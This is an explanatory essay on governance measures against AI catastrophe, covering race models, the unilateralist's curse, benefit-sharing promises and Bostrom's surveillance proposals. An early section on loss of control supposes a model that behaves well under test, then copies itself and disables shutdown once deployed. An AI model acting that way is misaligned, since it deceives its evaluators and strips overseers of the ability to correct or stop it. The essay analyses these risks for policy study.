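# Governance measures against AI catastrophe, and whether fallible people can apply them

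## The danger, the proposed measures and the ways people fail

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, institutions and company rules that people use to try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns catastrophe, meaning harm so widespread or lasting that a society, or humanity as a whole, might not recover. Philosophers, computer scientists and politicians have proposed many measures, from voluntary cooperation between laboratories to a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems. People will have to carry out whichever measure a society picks, and people misread risks, make slips, break promises and abuse power. As a result, a measure that seems sound in theory may achieve little in practice, or do harm of its own.

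Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included general wisdom and social skills among those fields, so a chess computer does not qualify. Neither does a corporation, which is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Some writers define it by human values and interests instead, as does the glossary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. If the makers want something that is bad for everyone else, an AI that reliably pursues it meets only the first definition.

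The companies and state projects that train the most capable models of their time are the frontier developers. For METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the skills models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker at judgement than at coding: when METR asked them to design new tests, its staff found not one of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An earlier METR investigation estimated that models at the developer Anthropic have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with human researchers still in control, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

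### What could go wrong

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with ten million or more deaths. Writers on the subject mostly consider three ways this could happen: people lose control of misaligned systems, someone uses AI to kill on a mass scale, or a small group uses AI to seize power.

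People could lose control of AI slowly, as it takes over more jobs and decisions until they depend on it too heavily to replace it, even if it no longer does what they want. They could also lose control quickly, if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the early stage of such a process can look harmless. Where human work is the bottleneck, halving the human share at most doubles the pace of progress, but cutting that share to one per cent allows a pace about a hundred times the original.

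The weak point is supervision. Developers correct a model partly by having people spot bad behaviour and penalise it in training. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this to fail once systems act in ways that their evaluators can no longer notice or understand. A carmaker can recall a faulty car, but a model that behaved well under test and badly afterwards might have copied itself and disabled the means of shutting it down before anyone found out. Sceptics reply that a machine will have no particular motive to act against people. The usual answer is that it needs no such motive, because extra resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half put the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment through loss of control at ten per cent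 or more.

Mass-casualty misuse requires only an obedient AI system and a person who wants to kill. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and an engineered pathogen could spread faster and kill a larger share of those it infects. Rapid technical progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise needed to make a weapon. Armed drones are another worry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person alive.

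Obedient AI also makes it easier to seize power. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can desert him. If obedient AI systems replaced them, a ruler, a company or a few insiders with hidden access could take and keep control with hardly any followers.

### Why alignment does not settle the matter

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that once alignment is solved, aligned AI will solve the rest. The dictator's army illustrates why, since it is perfectly aligned with the dictator. Developers might learn from technical safety work how to build systems that obey, but that would not settle whom the systems obey, who may build them, or how long everyone waits for the tests.

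Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, must be either safe or unable to do considerable harm. One careful laboratory is therefore not enough, and a safety method has to reach the developers least inclined to use it. Time may also be short. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems doing research would probably compress a century of technical progress into a decade, and they doubt that institutions designed for slower change would cope. Some decisions would have to be made before any superintelligence existed to advise on them.

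Developers make decisions under pressure from rivals, who may gain by taking risks that a cautious developer declines. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reported. Such disputes are partly about facts, but they are also about who has the right to set the pace, a question that alignment research doesn't answer.

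### The measures on offer

In an early survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted proposals for what societies might do into five classes: do nothing, integrate AGI with society, regulate research, enhance human capabilities, and relinquish the technology. They treated constraints on the machines themselves separately.

They thought doing nothing made sense only for someone confident that AGI was very far off, that it carried no major risk, that little useful work was possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They considered none of these beliefs justified.

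The economist Robin Hanson favours integration, which means giving AGIs a place in law and the economy so that they gain more from trading with people than from robbing them. The survey's counter-example is the working horse. The number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, because once the combustion engine arrived, a horse's work no longer paid for its feed. Law might protect people where economics did not, but only AGIs with the right values could enforce it against other powerful AGIs. Integration therefore requires people to have already worked out how to make AGIs safe, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

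The survey cautiously supports regulation. The proposals it collects include boards that review AGI research much as universities review medical studies, a treaty obliging states to restrict research once experts find reasonable cause for concern, public money for safety work, and surveillance to catch secret projects. It acknowledges objections, including that a single uncooperative country could undo the efforts of all the others, but it considers an arms race one of the worst possible scenarios, so it concludes that regulation is worth attempting. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) takes much of its list of interventions from the survey and adds the awkward condition that whoever steers research has to know which activities raise the risk and which lower it.

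Enhancement would bring people closer to the machines' level, most radically through uploading, which copies a human mind into a computer. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it might give people more time, but noted that an uploaded research team running at high speed could have tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy.

They rejected relinquishment as unviable because they found no case of a society permanently giving up so general a technology. That conclusion applies less clearly to a temporary stop or a ban on superintelligence alone. One idea from relinquishment proposals, policing hardware, has lasted. Governments may find hardware easier to police than software because a small number of expensive factories make advanced chips. *Taking control* (2023) proposed limits on computing power alongside a multinational consortium, a "CERN for AI" modeled on the European physics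 laboratory.

The survey groups proposals by their general approach to AGI, but we can better judge how well a measure would work with fallible people by asking what it changes and whom it relies on.

| What the measure changes | Examples | People it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Promises to share benefits, funding for safety research, deterrence between states | Rivals who must believe one another |
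| Permission to build | Licences, limits on computing power, a pause, a halt | Licensing officials and treaty inspectors |
| Ownership | A joint international project, widely spread shares | Directors, member states, shareholders |
| Oversight | Audits, inspections, surveillance | Auditors, inspectors, police |
| The decision-makers | Cognitive enhancement, advice from AI | Whoever selects the enhancement or the adviser |

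A pause ends after a set time or once a stated condition is met, whereas a halt has no fixed end date. Both depend on verification, which means using inspections or technical methods to check that parties are keeping an agreement. Limits on computing power typically cap the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) that a developer may use in one training run.

### Five kinds of failure

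Misjudgement is a wrong belief about risk, held in good faith, such as a walker's mistaken belief that the ice on a lake will hold him. People can overestimate a risk as easily as they underestimate it. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that expertise in AI makes anyone reliable at forecasting AGI, because forecasters get no quick feedback on predictions about events decades away and people judge rare dangers badly. Better data have not ended the disagreement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks there than METR's benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing.

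An accident is an operating error in a system that people meant to run safely, such as when a nurse who knows the right dose picks up the wrong syringe. Automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026.

Defection is breaking or evading a commitment to gain an advantage. For example, a flatmate defects if he signs up to the cleaning rota but skips his turn whenever the others are away. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, feared that most nations would violate an AGI treaty if they could develop the technology in secret, even if nuclear war was a possible result.

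Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, like a restaurant inspector who accepts free meals from the places he grades. Lobbying is the familiar channel, and many established interests stand to profit from faster or slower AGI development. Access is a less obvious channel, because any overseer who needs a developer's consent to inspect it has a reason to stay on good terms. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report on its research and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. The episode is not a sign of capture at METR, which disclosed the redactions.

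Overreach is using powers beyond their purpose or after the need for them has passed. For example, a neighbour given a key to water the plants overreaches by reading the letters on the desk, or by keeping the key after the owners return from holiday.

These failures call for different remedies, and the remedies can conflict. Better information helps against misjudgement, and backup safeguards help against accidents. Verification helps against defection, but it requires inspectors with access and powers. Developers can win those inspectors over, and governments can use the same powers against their critics.

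### An argument that cuts both ways

The most obvious reason to restrain AI developers is that people are fallible. Developers may be wrong about their own systems, and competition tempts them to cut corners. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each ran an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and real developers' risks are not independent because they share methods and therefore errors, but a careful developer still cannot make the others safe.

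An authority over all ten could lower that risk, but it would also consist of fallible people, and its mistakes would affect everyone at once. *Taking control* cites British and American polls in which 82 per cent of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI and 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog". The watchdog would need a chief and staff, and there is no obvious reason to distrust them less. MacAskill and Moorhouse encounter the same difficulty with surveillance, which could expose a bioterrorist or a group plotting a coup but could equally help an authoritarian government find dissenters.

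One way to break the tie is to ask which errors people can undo. An overcautious regulator delays medicines and wealth. A later government can reverse the decision, though too late for those who died waiting for a cure. After a misaligned superintelligence, people may get no second attempt. This favours restraint, but only while people can still reverse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a world government with no rival states, and with AI to entrench its constitution, could last for an extremely long time. Its overreach might be as permanent as the catastrophe it set out to prevent. The case for a measure therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders would notice its overseers' mistakes and could still correct them.

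## Bostrom's early proposals on cooperation and shared benefits

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is mostly about how machine superintelligence might arise and why its makers might fail to control it. Near the end, he discusses what developers and governments could agree on beforehand. He asks developers to cooperate and to promise to share what they gain, but he doesn't propose an authority that could force anyone to comply.

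Bostrom's central proposal is the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted collaboration to start early. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, summarises his reasoning that people have little reason to hold out for better terms while nobody knows who stands to gain most from working together. The drawback is that few people think the project is important enough to bother with at such an early stage, so stating a principle was perhaps as much collaboration as anyone could expect.

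A company could put the principle into practice with a windfall clause, an advance promise to share any enormous profits. In Bostrom's example, shareholders would keep everything up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole would receive the rest. The promise costs a company almost nothing when it signs, because hardly any company expects to earn that much.

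Bostrom also argued for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Cheap, quickly made vaccines, for example, are worth more if they come before cheap gene synthesis than after it. A foundation can speed up a protective technology by funding vaccine or alignment research without any rival's consent, but slowing a dangerous technology takes nearly everybody, because a developer that slows down alone may only change who gets there first. Research on a protective technology can also lead to a dangerous one. Work on uploading, for instance, might first produce a crude brain-like AI that is harder to control than a faithful copy of a human mind would have been.

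### A race in which rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of what happens without cooperation, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

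Suppose one team has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.9, while its rival has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.4. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4. The less capable team wins because it took fewer precautions, and the world faces a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

How much teams cut safety depends partly on enmity, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The number of teams, *n*, also matters, as does the spread of their capabilities, which are equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Cutting safety gains a team little when µ is large, because capability usually decides the race, but when µ is small, willingness to cut safety decides it.

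The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because its own AI is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*). However, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

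*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever µ is at least *en*. When µ is lower, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with enmity and the number of teams.

A team that learns only its own capability becomes careful if it is strong, because it will probably win and wants its AI to work. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little reason to take extra precautions. The strongest team still wins in this version of the model, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

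When everyone's capability is public, the leader tries to deter the runner-up from cutting safety to catch up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can draw level only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's own safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity, so the leader settles there. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Knowing more about rivals can therefore make matters worse, because a leader who sees a rival just behind cuts precautions to stay ahead instead of setting them for an average race, as it would without that information.

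Putting µ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but the other effects have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can lower the risk because they are less likely to all be weak. If µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams. They are more hesitant about secrecy, since teams that hide their progress find it harder to reach agreements. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew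 how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores for their new models, so they are probably closer to the case of public knowledge.

In the model, a promise to share the windfall can also lower *e*, because a team that expects a fair share of a rival's success minds losing less. Every team can then take more safety precautions. If rivals do not believe the promise, *e* does not change.

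In a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is fair for faults that show up in ordinary use, because they drive customers away, but weaker for faults that stay hidden until the system is powerful. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which is a larger flaw where fallible people are concerned.

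### Well-meaning developers who misjudge

Misjudgement can do the damage even without a race or enmity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that all want what is best for the world and could each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and sprays, so the planet cools. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group acts too often. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but they bred into a pest that destroyed large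 areas of farmland.

If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose five developers, none of them greedy or unusually careless, have each built a system that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten developers it would be 65 per cent.

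Real developers share methods, so a flaw that misleads one may well mislead the rest. In the following table, each developer's chance of error stays at 10 per cent, and only the shared part of that risk changes. In the middle row, a faulty test misleads all five developers at once 5 per cent of the time, and separate mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 10 per cent.

| Source of the errors | Chance of release if any one can act | Chance of release if a majority must agree |
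|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half from a shared fault | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also make voting less effective against it. A vote among five independent judges is an excellent safeguard, but voting gives no protection when all five rely on the same broken instrument. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), cited work showing that voting can tolerate some correlation. Under a voting rule, five developers with different test methods are therefore safer than five who all use the best one.

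Their remedy is a principle of conformity. Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to pool evidence and talk. Another is to copy experienced bidders at auctions, who bid lower because they know that the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. A developer inclined to release a system would ask what it should believe if every other developer had looked at a similar system and declined to release it. Few people can do this calculation well, so the paper also offers a simpler rule, which is to keep one's opinion but act as the law or a majority vote directs.

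Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If the system is safe and each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one blocks it. A single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution, although national interest explains many of these vetoes. If a release could not be reversed, too many vetoes may be better than too few.

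If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who judged the project a mistake and so never acquired the means to pursue it. This could heavily bias a vote among frontier developers, since people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build have mostly not founded companies to build it. Letting everyone affected vote would correct this bias, but outsiders may lack the information they need, and some of it may be too dangerous to share with them.

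The best argument against conformity comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear the world would be better off if people had always followed their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues from that concession. The defence of the principle is that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones, and that scholars of earlier centuries were so deferential that a little rashness did them good. Science now rewards originality, so deference may no longer offset rashness. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also worry that conformity helps groups that are already powerful to act together. Society does not want Mafia bosses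 to get better at sticking to a joint decision, and it might not want a cartel of AI companies to either.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought that institutions already contain the curse in most areas of life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to detect harm. The curse is a problem where no later check will prevent the harm, as with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three categories. On his argument, a working regulator would reduce developers' need for self-restraint, but they would still have to restrain themselves if the regulator were ineffective or captured.

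### What developers should share

Sharing information is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but in the race model it can increase the danger. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom addressed this conflict by asking what developers should share.

Bostrom saw openness about safety techniques as plainly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. Openness about goals and governance is generally welcome too, since rivals who like a project's aims have less reason to race it. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it can also intensify the race. Publishing algorithms and source code spreads useful technology, and he thought the near-term effects were good on balance. The danger comes in the final stage, when open code would bring more developers close to the front.

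Developers in a close race cannot pause without losing it. Suppose a control method needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a week's lead cannot. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough developers near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguard.

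Many people favoured openness for a different reason, which was to keep a small group from monopolising AI. Elon Musk gave this as a motive for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed that openness lowers the chance of monopoly, but doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. If developers copy the same code, their systems may share the same flaw. He also pointed out that under the compromise of being open now and secretive later, other people cannot treat a developer's openness as a promise to share, because the developer can reverse it. OpenAI showed this in 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its technical report on the model.

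How fast people think superintelligence should be developed depends partly on whose welfare they count. Nearly 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and superintelligence might bring medicine that saves some people now living. Those who care chiefly about people alive today therefore have a reason to accept a faster and closer race, while those who give equal weight to future generations will care far more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe.

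Bostrom argued for involving outsiders because developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities. They get constant feedback on capabilities but very little on safety. Outsiders who do not share the team's hopes may correct this self-deception. He made an exception for unusually altruistic teams, because outsiders might lower their standards, but he noted that most teams will believe they qualify.

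### Twelve aims for governments

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, shifted the focus from developers to public policy. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change anyone's priorities, whatever those were to begin with, without arguing for one political philosophy. They arrived at twelve desiderata, or desirable features, under four headings.

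| Heading | What good governance would secure |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Progress towards safe superintelligence and its benefits; good safety methods in actual use; drastic measures if nothing else would avert a catastrophic failure to coordinate; political stability |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; a small allowance for values that cost little to satisfy; no needless upheaval in wealth and power |
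| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
| Process | Wise and technically informed decisions; the capacity to decide fast; rules that can adapt |

The argument for sharing the gains from superintelligence is based on both fairness and self-interest. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk if someone builds superintelligence, so in fairness she is entitled to part of the gains. While nobody knows who will win, an agreement to share is also in people's own interest, because it in effect insures them against losing. Most people would rather have secure control over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

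Sharing the benefits widely might also be cheap. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output would be enough to pay every person $40,000 a year at the 2018 population. The priority would then be to make sure that the rich give something, since how much they give would matter much less.

The process aims carry the most risk of overreach. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements faster than anyone can negotiate a treaty. Those powers would be as useful to a despot as to a wise council. Bostrom and colleagues list accountability among the norms that advanced AI could undermine, but none of their twelve desiderata gives anyone the power to remove the decision-makers.

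### Promises without enforcement

Nothing in the common good principle stops defection. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would support it before superintelligence existed, but that whoever then took the lead would be unlikely to share, especially with enemies. People might sign a windfall clause because they don't know who will win, but the winner will know by the time it has to pay. A company that had signed one would then have a fortune to protect and perhaps more power than the court meant to enforce the contract.

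The principle is also loose enough that developers can misjudge who meets it. Almost any developer can sincerely believe that it serves humanity and that its rivals do not. It may then conclude that the common good requires it to win, and the principle increases the enmity it was meant to reduce.

Defenders can reply that if the gains are as large as Bostrom and colleagues suppose, keeping the promise would cost the winner only a small part of its wealth, so the temptation to break it would be weaker than it looks. Developers can also rely on ownership instead of promises. Bostrom suggested in his analysis of openness that rivals hold shares in one another, run joint research ventures and let a trusted neutral body monitor their progress. A company that owns part of its competitor gains from the competitor's success without having to trust it, as long as property law survives. These arrangements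 probably work better between companies than between states, because a share of a rival's profits would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat.

The reader who predicted defection thought it could be avoided only if the parties collaborated so early and so closely that none could profit by leaving. The fullest form of such collaboration is a single joint project, which would remove the race altogether and also ease the unilateralist's curse. Merging the five developers in the earlier example would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 41 per cent to 10 per cent, even if the merged project had no better judgement than each developer alone. The advantage would disappear only if the merged project were more than four times as likely to misjudge as a single developer.

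Merging could make judgement worse. Rival companies have a motive to expose faults in one another's systems, and an employee who loses an argument about safety at one company can take it to another. A single project has neither check, and if everyone uses one design, nobody has an alternative ready if it proves unsound. Bostrom also thought that an international project might deserve almost unattainable security, such as near-complete isolation from the outside world, but isolation would shut out the people he wanted to bring in to counter groupthink.

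One reply is to build the checks into the project. If a reviewer with a separate method also had a 10 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system, both would approve it only 1 per cent of the time. If the reviewer relied on the project's own tests, the figure would rise towards 10 per cent. The reviewer would therefore need its own staff and methods, and the right to reject a system. Who grants that right depends on how the members govern the project.

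Miles Brundage made a more basic criticism in comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*. He wrote that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low "recalcitrance", meaning that AI systems become easy to improve once they reach a certain level. If improvement stays difficult, several developers may advance side by side for years. Finishing first would then be worth less than the race model assumes, which would weaken the motive to cut safety. But many developers would also hold dangerous systems at once. The unilateralist's curse is strongest under those conditions, and a purely voluntary agreement has the most signatories who could withdraw.

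Only an authority stronger than any developer can hold a winner to its promise or stop the one developer that refuses to wait. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accepted this for the worst cases. Their list of drastic measures includes intensive global surveillance, the suppression of dangerous knowledge and a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

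## Mass surveillance and world government as protection

A year later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) set out the case for two of those drastic measures, mass surveillance and a world authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or bring mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black one so far, and he credits luck more than careful policy.

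In his main example, a nuclear bomb can be made from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason. It could have confiscated batteries and glass, but it would probably have found the political will only after several cities had been destroyed.

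The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

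Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

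The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because disaster follows only if the urn contains a black ball, research continues until someone draws it, and the world is still semi-anarchic when that happens.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": almost anyone can build a bomb that destroys a city | A few people who want destruction |
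| 2a | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states, each afraid that the other will strike |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | A great many people, each doing slight harm for ordinary reasons |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the Earth into strange matter | Responsible people who mean no harm |

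A Type 1 technology has to be either extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

Type 0 risks come from misjudgement alone. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation. A world government would not necessarily have helped, since Type 0 covers only risks that people would take even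 if they were well coordinated.

### Policing everyone and governing the world

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, police them well enough to prevent attacks, and establish effective global governance. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he supports holding back particular lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers. Changing motives might work on a handful of rival states, but it offers little protection against a weapon that one person can use, or against ordinary temptation. He guesses that half the world's people would do something slightly harmful if it saved them even 1 per cent of their income.

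That leaves policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

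He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the system could still save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. The $140 figure is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate based on the cost of cameras and staff.

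If a single attack could kill billions, one country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. Some authority would therefore have to compel every state to monitor its citizens. The same authority could settle a "safe first strike" rivalry by banning the weapons and inspecting for them. Under the hypothesis, this authority need not be democratic, and a superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would suffice.

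Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for the danger to appear before building a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, but within a week of a laboratory publishing a result, a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom therefore raises the possibility of building the system early and keeping it on standby.

He recommends less than critics often assume. He says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also says the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. If it is true, he holds, only those two capacities together offer general protection. He does not say that anyone should build the Panopticon, and he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. He suggests starting with much smaller steps,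 such as background checks in some laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

### What imperfect police would achieve

Suppose that one person in ten million would cause mass destruction if they could. Among eight billion people, that is 800 people. If the police stop 99 per cent of them, 8 still succeed. If the surveillance system also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it flags 8 million of them.

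Whether eight failures are bearable depends on the weapon. If each attack destroys a city of ten million, about 80 million people die. That is roughly the toll of the Second World War, but only 1 per cent of humanity and far below Bostrom's threshold. If each attacker has a pathogen that can kill billions, one failure is enough to cross that threshold. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 800 attackers, the police would need about a 99.987 per cent chance of catching each one.

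In practice nobody would know how many attacks civilisation could withstand. Suppose the breaking point lies somewhere between 1 and 800 attacks, and is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Stopping half the attackers would then lower the risk of devastation by only about 10 per cent, because it helps only if the breaking point is above 400. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that changing people's motives would achieve little, but it applies to policing too. Stopping 99 per cent of the attackers would lower the risk by about 69 per cent.

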